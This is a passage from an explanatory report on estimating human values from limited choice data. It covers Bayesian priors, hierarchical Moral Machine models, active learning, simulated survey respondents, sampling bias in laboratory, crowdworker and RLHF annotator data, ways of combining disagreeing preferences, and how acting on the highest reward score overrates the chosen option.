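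3. They continued the training on real choices, with a learning rate a thousand times smaller, so that the network corrected BEAST's errors without losing the rest of what it had learned.

On the CPC15 test problems, a network trained only on the raw human data had an MSE of 0.0739, or a typical error of 27 percentage points. BEAST had an MSE of 0.0099 (10 points). The best earlier combination of BEAST with machine learning, which used BEAST's prediction as one of its inputs, had 0.0070, and the pretrained network had 0.0053 (7 points). The test set was small, and Bourgin and colleagues had tried about 20,000 network settings, so some of the pretrained network's improvement over the earlier combination may be luck.

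Their own dataset, choices13k, allows a better test. With 1% of the training data, the pretrained network had an MSE of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for the same network without pretraining. With 4%, it had an MSE of 0.0138. That is slightly better than a random forest, the best of the other kinds of algorithm they tried, achieved with all the data. The advantage then almost disappeared:

| Share of training data | Reduction in MSE from pretraining |
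|---|---|
| 1% | 0.023 |
| 25% | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 0.00002 |

The method assumes that BEAST is closer to the truth than a network with random settings. This is a safe assumption for gambles, because BEAST draws on decades of experiments. Its mistakes also do little harm where there are enough real choices to correct them. But if the real choices leave out some kind of problem, the network's predictions for that kind will stay close to BEAST's, whether or not BEAST is right. The tests did not cover this case, since the choices13k problems came from the same collection of 100,000 that the network had trained on.

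Bourgin and colleagues leave open whether a simpler theory, such as prospect theory, would work as well as BEAST. The question matters outside gambling because no theory of how people trade honesty against kindness has a predictive record like BEAST's.

### Borrowing from other people

Other people's choices can also serve as a prior. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) estimates the values of individual Moral Machine players from eight answers each. It describes every outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are young, female or doctors. It assumes that players are noisily rational and value each outcome by a weighted sum of these features.

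Eight answers can't determine 18 weights, so Kim and colleagues used a *hierarchical* model, which estimates the individuals and their group together. It assumes that each player's weights come from a bell curve around the group's average. The model uses everyone's answers to estimate that average, how much people differ, and which weights tend to go together. If players who put a high weight on infants usually put a high weight on pregnant women, an answer about one is evidence about the other.

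To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 players, fitted the model to each player's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with simpler models that either gave every player the same weights or fitted each player separately. Fitting players separately did not become more accurate in larger samples, because one player's answers had no effect on the estimates for another. The hierarchical model kept improving as the sample grew. It benefited both from allowing weights to differ between players and from using other players' answers to help estimate each player's weights.

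Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. A sample of 1,727 American players took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50–50. A quick answer may therefore indicate a large utility gap. Kim and colleagues suggest adding response times to the inference, which would extract more information from each of the eight answers.

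A single weight is enough to see how the borrowing works. Suppose, as a simplification, that each answer gives a noisy measurement of how much weight a player puts on saving the young. The best estimate then treats the group's average as if it were k extra answers from the player:

estimate = (n × player's own average + k × group average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of answers the player gave, and k is the variance of the noise in one answer divided by the variance between people. If answers are noisy and people are alike, k is large and the group gets a lot of weight.

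Suppose the noise variance is eight times the variance between people, so that k = 8. A player's eight answers then get half the weight, and the group average gets the other half. The group average is +1, which means people generally favour the young, but this player favours the old and her answers average −1. Her estimate is (8 × −1 + 8 × 1)/16 = 0, which wrongly implies that she doesn't care about age when she in fact holds a firm minority view. After 72 answers with the same average, her estimate would be −0.8.

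Statisticians call this pull towards the group *shrinkage*. On average it helps, and in this example it halves the expected squared error compared with using either the player's own answers or the group average alone. But the benefit goes to people near the average. If the variance between people is 1, then for anyone whose true weight is more than 1.7 away from the group's, their own answers alone would give a better estimate. If the weights follow a bell curve, that is about one person in 12, including the player who favours the old. A test that averages accuracy over all players will show an improvement, but it won't show that the estimates for these people got worse.

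The result also depends on how the analyst defines the group. In their prediction test, Kim and colleagues treated all the players in a sample as one group, though they suggest that a group could also be a country or a culture. A Danish player's estimate would move towards the average of the whole sample if everyone were one group, but towards the Danish average if the players were grouped by country. Her eight answers give little information about which average describes her better.

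### Asking the most informative questions

An analyst can also try to learn more from each answer instead of adding information from elsewhere. Suppose we want to know how many extra years of life would make up for one dependent child when a participant chooses between two kidney patients. We know only that the answer lies between 0 and 32. We first ask about a difference of 16 years, then about 8 or 24, depending on her answer, and so on. Each question halves the range, so five questions narrow it to a single year. If we picked the differences at random, it would take about 62 questions on average to do as well.

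This is *active learning*, in which an algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The halving method relies on every answer being right. If the participant answers the first question wrongly, the other four fall in the wrong half of the range. The most informative questions also tend to be close choices, where people waver most.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated participants to test how much such problems matter. They compared choosing questions at random with two active methods. One selects the pair of patients for which its current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many plausible models and selects the question on which their predictions differ most.

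The Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning when participants wavered over close calls. It kept this advantage when a participant's underlying weights varied a little between questions, but lost it when they varied a lot. In other simulations, the participant changed her mind after the first few comparisons. The Bayesian method recovered quickly if there were few features. But after a drastic change with many features, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their questions based on views she no longer held.

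Active learning also failed to help when the assumed model was badly wrong, for example when a participant followed a decision tree and the algorithm fitted a weighted sum. In that case, it can at best find the best weighted sum sooner. The answers may also be less useful for fitting a better model later, because questions chosen to estimate a weighted sum may not reveal a threshold. Random questions avoid this bias because they aren't chosen to suit any particular model.

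These are simulations, and real participants may have several of these problems at once. The simulations suggest using active learning for people with fairly settled views in a domain where we already know roughly how they decide.

When those conditions hold, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Villin and colleagues tested their algorithm, which chooses the setting for each demonstration, on 100 random mazes, each with three goals whose values it had to infer. By picking the mazes expected to be most informative, it learned as much from 20 demonstrations as it would have from 100 by going through the mazes in turn. In many of the mazes it chose, the expert could not reach any goal. These were informative because an expert who wanders aimlessly around a maze shows that she doesn't prefer any of its ordinary squares to the others.

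The advantage disappeared when all the available environments revealed the same things about the reward. Villin and colleagues also prove a limit on how well the learned reward works in new environments. Part of the error shrinks with every demonstration, but the rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so choosing among those environments cannot reduce it. The expert in the experiments was a program that followed noisy rationality exactly, with a β that the algorithm knew.

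### Models trained on many experiments

BEAST is a theory of one kind of choice, but with Centaur, published in 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to build a prior for almost any psychology experiment. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on written records of experiments. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, the records contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 tasks, and Centaur predicted choices better than every specialized model it was compared with.

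Predicting a participant's next choice is easier than simulating a participant. As *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains, each of Centaur's prompts contained one person's complete session, so Centaur can use what that person did earlier to predict their next choice. In a simulation, it has only its own earlier choices to build on. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur by simulation on a task in which the better option changes partway through. People adapt to the change, but Centaur tended to repeat the same choice indefinitely, a failure that was not apparent from its high predictive accuracy.

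*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (September 2026) reports a more favourable result. AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. Each experiment had 25 simulated participants, who each made about 96 choices between pairs of options. The researchers then tested the theories on ten set-aside human experiments and concluded that theories built from simulated data can generalize to people. This is compatible with the earlier failure, since a simulator may work for one kind of task and not for another. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also favours using Centaur to generate data, provided that researchers keep checking any simulator against new human data.

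*Not Even Wrong* objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. This matters a great deal for learning values, though hardly at all for forecasting the results of an experiment. Even a perfect version of Centaur would give us only a person's policy, and we would still need a choice model to work out which of the predicted choices were mistakes.

### Language models in place of respondents

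Researchers also use ordinary language models to predict how people would answer a survey. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much real data these predictions replace. It counts a model as worth r respondents if the model's average squared error equals that of a poll of r randomly chosen people. An analyst can combine the model's prediction with a real poll by counting it as r extra respondents, as the shrinkage formula counts the group average as k extra answers.

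On 961 questions from established surveys, sixteen models made predictions as accurate as polls of between 6 and 23 people. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, followed by GPT-6 Astra. If opinion is split 60–40, a poll of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Adding a prediction that accurate to a real poll reduces the poll's typical error by about 10% if it has 100 respondents, but only about 1% if it has 1,000.

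The models' training data may have included the answers to some of these questions. On one well-known American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, compared with 13 to 79 on the other six. Bang and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 250 questions from polls conducted after all of them had been trained. On these, the models were worth 7 to 49 respondents, so memory can't fully explain their success. The higher figures are partly due to the new polls being mainly from the United States and western Europe, where every model did better.

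Using several models hardly helped. On the established surveys, the sixteen together were worth 25 respondents, because they tended to make the same mistakes. They would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about people.

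Showing a model a few real poll results helped much more than adding other models. On a set of weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 31 respondents. Adding twelve other models raised this by 1.5, showing it the real results for three other questions from the same poll raised it by 7, and showing it half of the poll raised it by 19.

The gain was largest for subgroups, such as young voters. With no survey results to work from, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted a subgroup's answers about as well as a survey of 27 of its members would. Given the whole population's results, it did as well as a survey of 163. Most of this improvement comes from simple arithmetic. If a model overestimates support for a policy by ten points among everyone, it probably overestimates it by a similar amount among the young. We can cancel much of the error by taking the real result for everyone and adding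 the model's predicted gap between the young and the rest. This correction alone did as well as a survey of 116 respondents.

With a fixed budget, it was still better to ask people every question. Combining 50 respondents per question with Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 81 respondents, compared with 72 for asking 100 people half of the questions and using their answers to help the model predict the rest.

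Other tests have had less favorable results, especially those of *digital twins*, which are language models instructed to answer as particular people. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly. This doesn't contradict Bang and colleagues, because a poll of two dozen people would also estimate it poorly. In the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith and colleagues add that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

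Predictions for individuals are weaker still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins with the people they were modelled on. According to *synthetic respondents*, an online overview of such research, the correlation between their answers averaged 0.20 across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers. Giving the model more information about the person may not solve this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions fail to make simulated individuals faithful. Judging by its title, the simulations instead produce something close to the average answer to each question. The player who wanted to save the old had the same problem with the hierarchical model, but her own answers would eventually have corrected it. When a digital twin is used in place of a person, nobody collects the answers that would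 show it was wrong.

A language model's usefulness also varies greatly from question to question. Gao, Han and Liang (2026) asked in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* how much task-specific data another algorithm would need to match a language model's predictions. In a long-running American household survey, it would need a considerable amount for some economic variables and much less for others. Bang and colleagues found that the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of their best model's squared error. They recommend keeping full samples of real people for any single high-stakes question and for populations that are underrepresented online.

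### Where no data can check the prior

An analyst can test a prior by using it to predict answers left out of the estimation, as all of these studies did. This test works only for the kinds of questions people have answered.

Researchers can use a prior to choose between explanations that fit the recorded behaviour equally well. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies behaviour driven by rewards that may change over time, and picks the sequence of reward functions that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping the same reward function for as long as one function can explain the behaviour. This is sensible for someone whose tastes rarely change. But if her tastes changed more often than is needed to explain the behaviour, the algorithm will miss some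 of the changes, and watching her longer under the same conditions won't necessarily expose the error.

Simulated respondents have a similar limit, since they can't detect a change of opinion that has left no trace in the model's training data or its prompt. The essay *AI polls are fake polls* argues that they can't replace polling because polling collects new data about what people think, while a simulation only processes existing data. But the essay understates their value as a prior, because their predictions make small polls more accurate.

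The problem is greatest for questions unlike any that people have answered. Suppose a kidney survey includes gains of up to 25 years of life. One prior assumes that every extra year has equal value, and another assumes the same for the first 30 years but that later years have no value. Both predict the same answers to every question in the survey, so testing them on held-out answers cannot show which is better. If a new treatment offers some patients 60 extra years, that gain is worth twice as much under the first prior as under the second. Finding out which prior is closer to people's values would require asking them about gains of more than 30 years.

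## Decisions from unrepresentative people and settings

A confidence interval measures only chance error. It assumes that the people who answered are a random sample of the people we want to learn about, and that they chose under the conditions we care about. If either assumption fails, more answers of the same kind won't correct the estimate.

### Why more answers do not help

Suppose people in group X pick A over B 70% of the time, and people in group Y pick A 20% of the time. The population is half X and half Y, so 45% of its choices go to A. But an online survey attracts four people from X for every one from Y, so it shows 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% for A.

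With 1,000 answers, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%. With 100,000 answers, it runs from 59.7% to 60.3%. Neither interval contains 45%, and the larger survey is more misleading because it looks more certain. With β = 1, the survey answers imply that A's utility is 0.41 higher than B's, whereas the whole population's choices would imply that B's is 0.20 higher, so the survey gets even the ranking wrong.

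This survey is off by 15 percentage points no matter how many people visit the website. Even with a million answers, it is about as accurate as a random sample of 11 people giving one answer each, which would also have a typical error of 15 points.

### Correcting for who answered

If the survey recorded each person's group, we can correct the imbalance by *reweighting*. We count each X's answer 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each Y's answer 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which makes the weighted share for A 45%. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents are Ys, the result is almost as precise as one from a random sample of the same size.

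Reweighting works badly when the survey reached few Ys. If only ten of the 1,000 respondents are Ys, each Y's answer counts 50 times. We would expect two of the ten to pick A, but four or more will do so by chance about one time in eight, and the estimate will then be around 55% or higher. The interval extends more than 12 points in each direction, and surveying another thousand Xs would hardly narrow it.

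The method also fails if the survey didn't record the trait that matters. Suppose X and Y differ in whether they have ever been seriously ill, but the survey recorded only age and sex. We can match the population's ages and sexes and still have too many Xs. Even if the survey recorded the right trait, the Ys who answered may differ from the Ys who didn't. If Ys who never visit such websites pick A more often than those who do, the corrected figure of 45% is also wrong, and we couldn't tell from the survey.

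### Who played the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars, drew a large but unrepresentative group of players. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly 500,000 of the game's 2.3 million players filled in an optional questionnaire. About 70% of players were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which uses the questionnaires, reports that the majority were under 30.

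To check whether this mattered, Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match census data. They divided people into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, and dropped the 20 cells that contained no players, which covered less than 4% of the population. Reweighting hardly changed the five strongest preferences and left their order the same. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much.

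We should expect this if the groups in the questionnaire mostly agree. Men were about six percentage points less inclined than women to spare female characters, but both sexes leaned towards sparing them. None of the six traits in the questionnaire reversed any of the nine preferences the game measured.

The check is good evidence that the surplus of young men did not distort the main American results. It cannot test the assumption, which Awad and colleagues call strong, that players resembled non-players of the same age, sex, income and education. People who seek out a game about whom a car should kill may judge these dilemmas differently from similar people who find the idea repellent.

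Differences between countries were larger. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a group made up largely of Latin American countries. A worldwide average therefore depends on how countries are weighted. Awad and colleagues mention weighting them by their share of the players, by population, or equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as China. They consider each option justifiable but open to criticism. More data could not settle the choice, which depends on whose values the estimate is supposed to describe.

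They suggest that the players may roughly represent the people most interested in self-driving cars and likely to buy them early. That would suit a manufacturer's market research, but the people such a car might hit include many who would never buy one.

A representative sample would not make the answers right either. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that if a culture places less value on members of a minority, a self-driving car that follows the culture's pooled preferences will too. The designers of the Moral Machine could reply that their scenarios leave out race. Kim and colleagues answer that leaving it out is an ethical choice and makes the data a less accurate record of the culture.

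The form of the question also affected the results. Players had to decide which of two groups would die, and their choices suggested that they valued some lives above others. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) instead asked people about one policy at a time, such as whether cars should save children over the elderly, save the elderly over children, or treat them equally. Most people chose equal treatment. Bigman and Gray conclude that the game's format produced the apparent preference for inequality.

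The two formats may measure different things. People can endorse equal treatment in a policy question without choosing who dies, but in the game they have to choose. However, a player who wants the car to ignore age cannot express that preference in a single dilemma, and collecting millions more dilemmas would not have changed that.

### The laboratory and the crowdsourcing site

Choices between gambles provide a more exact test of how much the setting matters. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared data from the CPC15 competition with choices13k, the much larger online dataset. The CPC15 participants were 446 students at two Israeli universities, who each made 750 choices in a laboratory and earned an average of 45 shekels. The choices13k participants were American crowdworkers, who each made 200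 choices.

Thomas and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

| Network trained on | MSE × 100 on new CPC15 problems | MSE × 100 on new choices13k problems |
|---|---|---|
| CPC15 (laboratory) | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| choices13k (online) | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The laboratory network's typical error rose from 7 percentage points to 17 when it predicted the crowdworkers' choices. The online network's error rose from 11 to 14 when it predicted the laboratory participants' choices. If the two groups chose alike, the online network, which was trained on thousands of problems, should have predicted the small laboratory dataset well. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the online network did well on new problems from its own dataset, and simpler algorithms also did worse when they switched datasets.

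The students and crowdworkers differed most when one gamble was clearly better. For example, gamble A has a 5% chance of paying $12, a 5% chance of paying $14 and a 90% chance of paying $96. Gamble B has a 10% chance of paying $12, a 5% chance of paying $90 and an 85% chance of paying $96. For any amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more, so nobody who only wants more money has a reason to pick B. In nearly all problems of this kind, the students chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. For the crowdworkers, the range was 62% to 97%.

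Thomas and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers' choices were noisier. They modelled some of them as guessing and the rest as choosing like the students but less reliably, which amounts to a lower β. In the best fit, 28% guessed and the others had a β 0.62 times the students'. If 90% of students choose a gamble, the model predicts that 80% of the crowdworkers who aren't guessing will choose it, or 72% of all crowdworkers once the guessers are included.

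Adding this noise to the laboratory network reduced its error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, closing well over half of the gap between its error and that of the network trained on choices13k. Some improvement was expected because Thomas and colleagues fitted the noise to choices13k, but they adjusted only two numbers to predict answers to thousands of problems.

This affects utilities inferred from choice frequencies. With β = 1, a 90% share implies a utility gap of 2.20, while a 72% share implies a gap of about 0.9. An analyst who ignored the noise would conclude that crowdworkers care less than half as much as students about the difference between the two gambles.

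Crowdworkers may in fact care less, since choices alone can't separate weak preferences from noisy ones. The problems with a clearly better gamble help separate the two. If we assume that both groups prefer more money to less, picking the worse gamble has to be a mistake. This assumption is normative but mild, and it supports the explanation based on noise. It doesn't prove that noise accounts for the whole difference in the other problems, where tastes for risk could also differ.

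### Which dataset shows what people value

Laboratory data are not necessarily better than data from crowdworkers. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that laboratory participants also often fail to follow instructions, and that crowdworkers have scored higher than them on a similar attention check. Students at two universities are also a narrow group. The experiments differed in country, pay and length, so we can't tell which difference produced the noise.

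For gambles like these, the laboratory data are probably better for measuring how strongly people prefer one option, and choices13k for studying how preferences vary across problems. The kind of noise in the model pulls every share towards 50% but never past it, so it doesn't change which gamble the majority chooses. An analyst could estimate the noise from problems where one gamble is clearly better, then correct the rest of the online data for it.

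A model trained only to predict choices13k as accurately as possible makes no such correction. Thomas and colleagues point out that the network that predicted the dataset better than every human-devised theory had learned the crowdworkers' noise along with their preferences. An assistant that copied that network would sometimes recommend a gamble that is worse in every respect.

We can learn little about larger decisions from either dataset. Both consist of choices between two gambles for small sums, and someone who takes a risk with a few dollars may refuse a similar one with their pension.

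### Who compares answers for chatbots

Developers of language models also have to decide whom to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists their choices, such as how many annotators to hire, whether the annotators should represent the public, and whether to drop those who often give unexpected answers. It finds that published methods differ strikingly on these points, often with only partial justification or none. Dropping annotators is a decision about whose views count, and Ghafouri and colleagues showed that it can reverse many majority verdicts.

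Public datasets give a better idea of who does the work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones. The oldest is HH, which Anthropic released in 2022 for training helpful and harmless assistants.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
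| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The HH annotators made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average. From another 100,000 comparisons by the same 115 people, we would learn more about their tastes but nothing about anyone else's. We also cannot reweight the data, because HH does not record who made which judgment.

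In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to reach a wider range of people. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. For Britain and the United States, they used samples of 300 people matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they set quotas to represent each region of the world similarly. Participants talked with 21 chatbots about subjects of their choice and rated the answers. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

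*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) found that its 901 American respondents from Prolific were younger, more educated and more liberal than the general population, and less likely to be Black or Hispanic. Researchers often narrow the pool further. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 2,296 Prolific annotators, all with at least 100 previous submissions and an approval rate of 99% or more. This requirement excludes careless workers, but it may favour people who are good at guessing what a researcher wants.

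Kirk and colleagues tested whether it matters who is asked. They let randomly drawn groups choose the chatbot with the highest average rating, then calculated how much everyone else would have liked it. Small groups were more likely than large ones to pick a chatbot that others rated poorly. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose worse for the population than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white people chose slightly better for the population on average but worse for people who weren't white, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white group.

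The chatbots date from 2023, so their rankings no longer matter, but the method would work with any set of models. Some of the regional differences may be due to chance. For example, one model ranked seven places higher among Africans than overall, but Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings.

### A biased choice of answers

Even an ideal sample of annotators can only choose between the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the comparisons can't show that anyone wanted a reply that draws on faith.

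Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. They commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had prepared to reflect different values, such as traditional versus secular values, or an emphasis on security versus self-expression. People in every country differed widely. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all of their answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

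Developers usually draw candidate answers independently from one or more models. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four such answers included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasized security. Using more models hardly helped, because they all leaned the same way. Asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single request raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasized security from 30% to 53%.

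The researchers then trained models to express a given value, using each kind of data. Models trained on the usual answers beat the originals only about as often as chance, while those trained on the more varied answers won 70 to 90% of the time. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn such preferences from the varied data, but not that the trained models would satisfy real people who hold them.

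Community Alignment uses this more varied kind of candidate answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked the dataset for a bias toward answers that agree with the user. In the English part, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest. If chatbots learn to flatter users from human comparisons, training on this dataset would do little to encourage it.

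### How often annotators disagree

Two people often prefer different answers. *TaP* (2025) reports that pairs of human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of a sample of 300 comparisons, and gives 60 to 75% as the usual range. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportions, 80% agreement would mean that about 89% of people preferred one answer and 11% the other, and 65% agreement would mean a split of about 77% to 23%.

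AI annotators in the same study agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and with the humans about 80 to 90% of the time. *TaP* concludes that AI annotations reliably reflect human preferences. They may reliably reflect the majority's preferences, but annotators who nearly always agree can't reproduce the disagreement among people.

Disagreement isn't always related to demographics. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people about each of its everyday scenarios and collected about 23,000 judgments on which action was preferable. People of different nationalities, ages and sexes chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. This is some evidence that an unbalanced sample may do little harm, but the comparison uses averages over many scenarios. Two groups could both choose the assertive action half the time and still disagree about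 when to be assertive.

Reward models are least reliable where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* selected the answers on which its annotators differed most and compared the average human score with scores from several kinds of model. By one measure of disagreement, no correlation was above 0.34. The low correlations are partly to be expected, because average scores for divisive answers tend to cluster in the middle, leaving less variation to predict.

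### One utility function for people who disagree

Most training methods fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, treating preferences as "homogeneous and static", as Smart and colleagues put it.

With β = 1, the Xs' choices imply that A is better by 0.85, and the Ys' choices imply that B is better by 1.39. Even in a perfectly balanced sample, the pooled choices imply that B is better by 0.20, which is wrong for both groups. A system that used this figure would give the Xs the option they like less. It would also give up B for any other benefit worth more than 0.20, although the Ys would want at least 1.39.

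Pooling also hides how much each person cares, because every answer counts once. Suppose eight people in ten slightly prefer a chatbot that jokes about illness, while the other two find the jokes very upsetting. If nobody makes mistakes, the choices split eight to two, and the estimated gap is 1.39 in favour of the jokes. But if each of the two is upset ten times as much as each of the others is amused, the jokes do more harm than good.

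In a kidney exchange, patients whose donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. To set priorities for such an algorithm, researchers asked 289 crowdworkers to compare eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or often, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. They fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all the answers and scaled the scores so that the most favoured patient had a score of 1. Among the patients whose cancer was in remission, the young light drinker scored 0.236 and the old heavy drinker scored 0.003. The algorithm found the largest possible number of matches, then chose the set of that size with the highest total score.

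*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) objects to treating these scores as values. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that saving the young patient is worth nine times as much.

The choice of scale can change which patients get kidneys. Suppose the exchange can help either three young light drinkers with cancer, or one of the most favoured patients and two old heavy drinkers with cancer. The first group's scores add up to 0.71 and the second's to 1.01, so the algorithm picks the second group. But the utilities in the noisy-rationality formula are the logarithms of these scores, which add up to −4.3 for the first group and −11.6 for the second. An algorithm that used them would pick the first group. Both scales fit the crowdworkers' answers equally well because nobody had asked the crowdworkers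 to compare groups of patients.

### Voting, sampling and separate models

Noothigattu and colleagues propose settling a self-driving car's dilemmas by vote. Their system learns a model of each person's preferences and combines these into a single model of society. For each dilemma, it uses the combined model to predict how people would rank the options, then applies a voting rule. They tried this on 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons from 1.3 million players. With only about 14 comparisons per player, the individual models must be very rough, although random errors would largely cancel in the combination.

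Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for two standard choice models, including noisy rationality, the option with the highest typical utility in the combined model is a winner under every common voting rule. They therefore don't have to choose between rules, and the system can decide quickly. But the result also means that the car follows a single utility function, so the vote settles less than it seems to, and most of the political choice lies in how the system combines people's models.

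Suppose two people prefer A by 0.5 each and a third prefers B by 3. If the combined model averages their utilities, B wins by 0.67. If the three vote, A wins by two to one. Unlike voting, averaging takes into account how much each person cares, but it only makes sense if a utility of 1 means the same for everyone, which we can't infer from their choices when β is unknown.

In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) preserves the disagreement among respondents instead of averaging it. She used the crowdworkers' answers to estimate how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across people. Whenever a new patient and donor enter the exchange, her algorithm randomly draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Some respondents had preferred a young, healthy patient who drank heavily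 over one who drank rarely. The single utility function never gave the heavy drinker priority, but the sampled weights sometimes do.

In simulations of five years of daily matching, Freedman's algorithm made as many matches as the earlier one, and the matched patients ranked higher on average in the sampled preferences. This is a weak test, because the simulations scored the algorithm by the same sampled preferences it had used to choose the matches. The stronger argument for sampling is that over many decisions it gives each view influence roughly in proportion to how many people hold it. But in a single decision, it could by chance follow an extreme view, and a patient who missed out on a kidney because of an unlucky draw might reasonably object.

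Where people don't have to share a decision, developers can avoid combining their preferences by giving each group or person a separate model. The PRISM data suggest that many people would benefit from this. When American participants saw the most popular chatbot next to three others picked at random, they chose it only 45% of the time. But a hospital with one kidney to allocate has to make a single decision, even if citizens' models disagree about who should receive it.

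Fitting separate models also leaves less data for each estimate. If we split Community Alignment evenly by country, sex and three age bands, each of the 30 groups would have about 120 annotators, and the confidence intervals would be more than five times as wide. People within a group would still disagree, since Zhang and colleagues found wide differences within every country they surveyed.

Fitting a separate model for each person avoids that problem but leaves even less data for each model. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies personalized training with PRISM, notes that few datasets have the properties this requires. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, too few to estimate separate weights for 20 features of an answer. A hierarchical model can compensate by using other people's comparisons, but it pulls the estimates for anyone with unusual values towards the average that a personal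 model was supposed to replace.

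## Acting on values learned from few decisions

An estimate of someone's values can predict their choices well and still be a poor guide to action. Prediction tests average the estimate's errors over typical options, but a system that acts on the estimate searches for the option with the highest score. That option may score highly because it is good or because the estimate overrates it.

### Why the highest score misleads

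Suppose 1,000 options are equally good, and the estimate of each one's utility has a random error of typical size σ. A system that scores ten of them and picks the highest will overrate its choice by about 1.5σ on average. With 100 options the figure is 2.5σ, and with all 1,000 it is 3.2σ. The overestimate grows because a longer search finds larger errors, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

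These errors do no harm, because any other option would have been just as good. If the options differ in value, part of a high score is real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for values and errors that are independent and normally distributed: the real share of an option's lead over the average is the variance of the values divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 4 above average is really about 2 above average. Searching harder still helps in this case, but the real gain is smaller than the gain in score.

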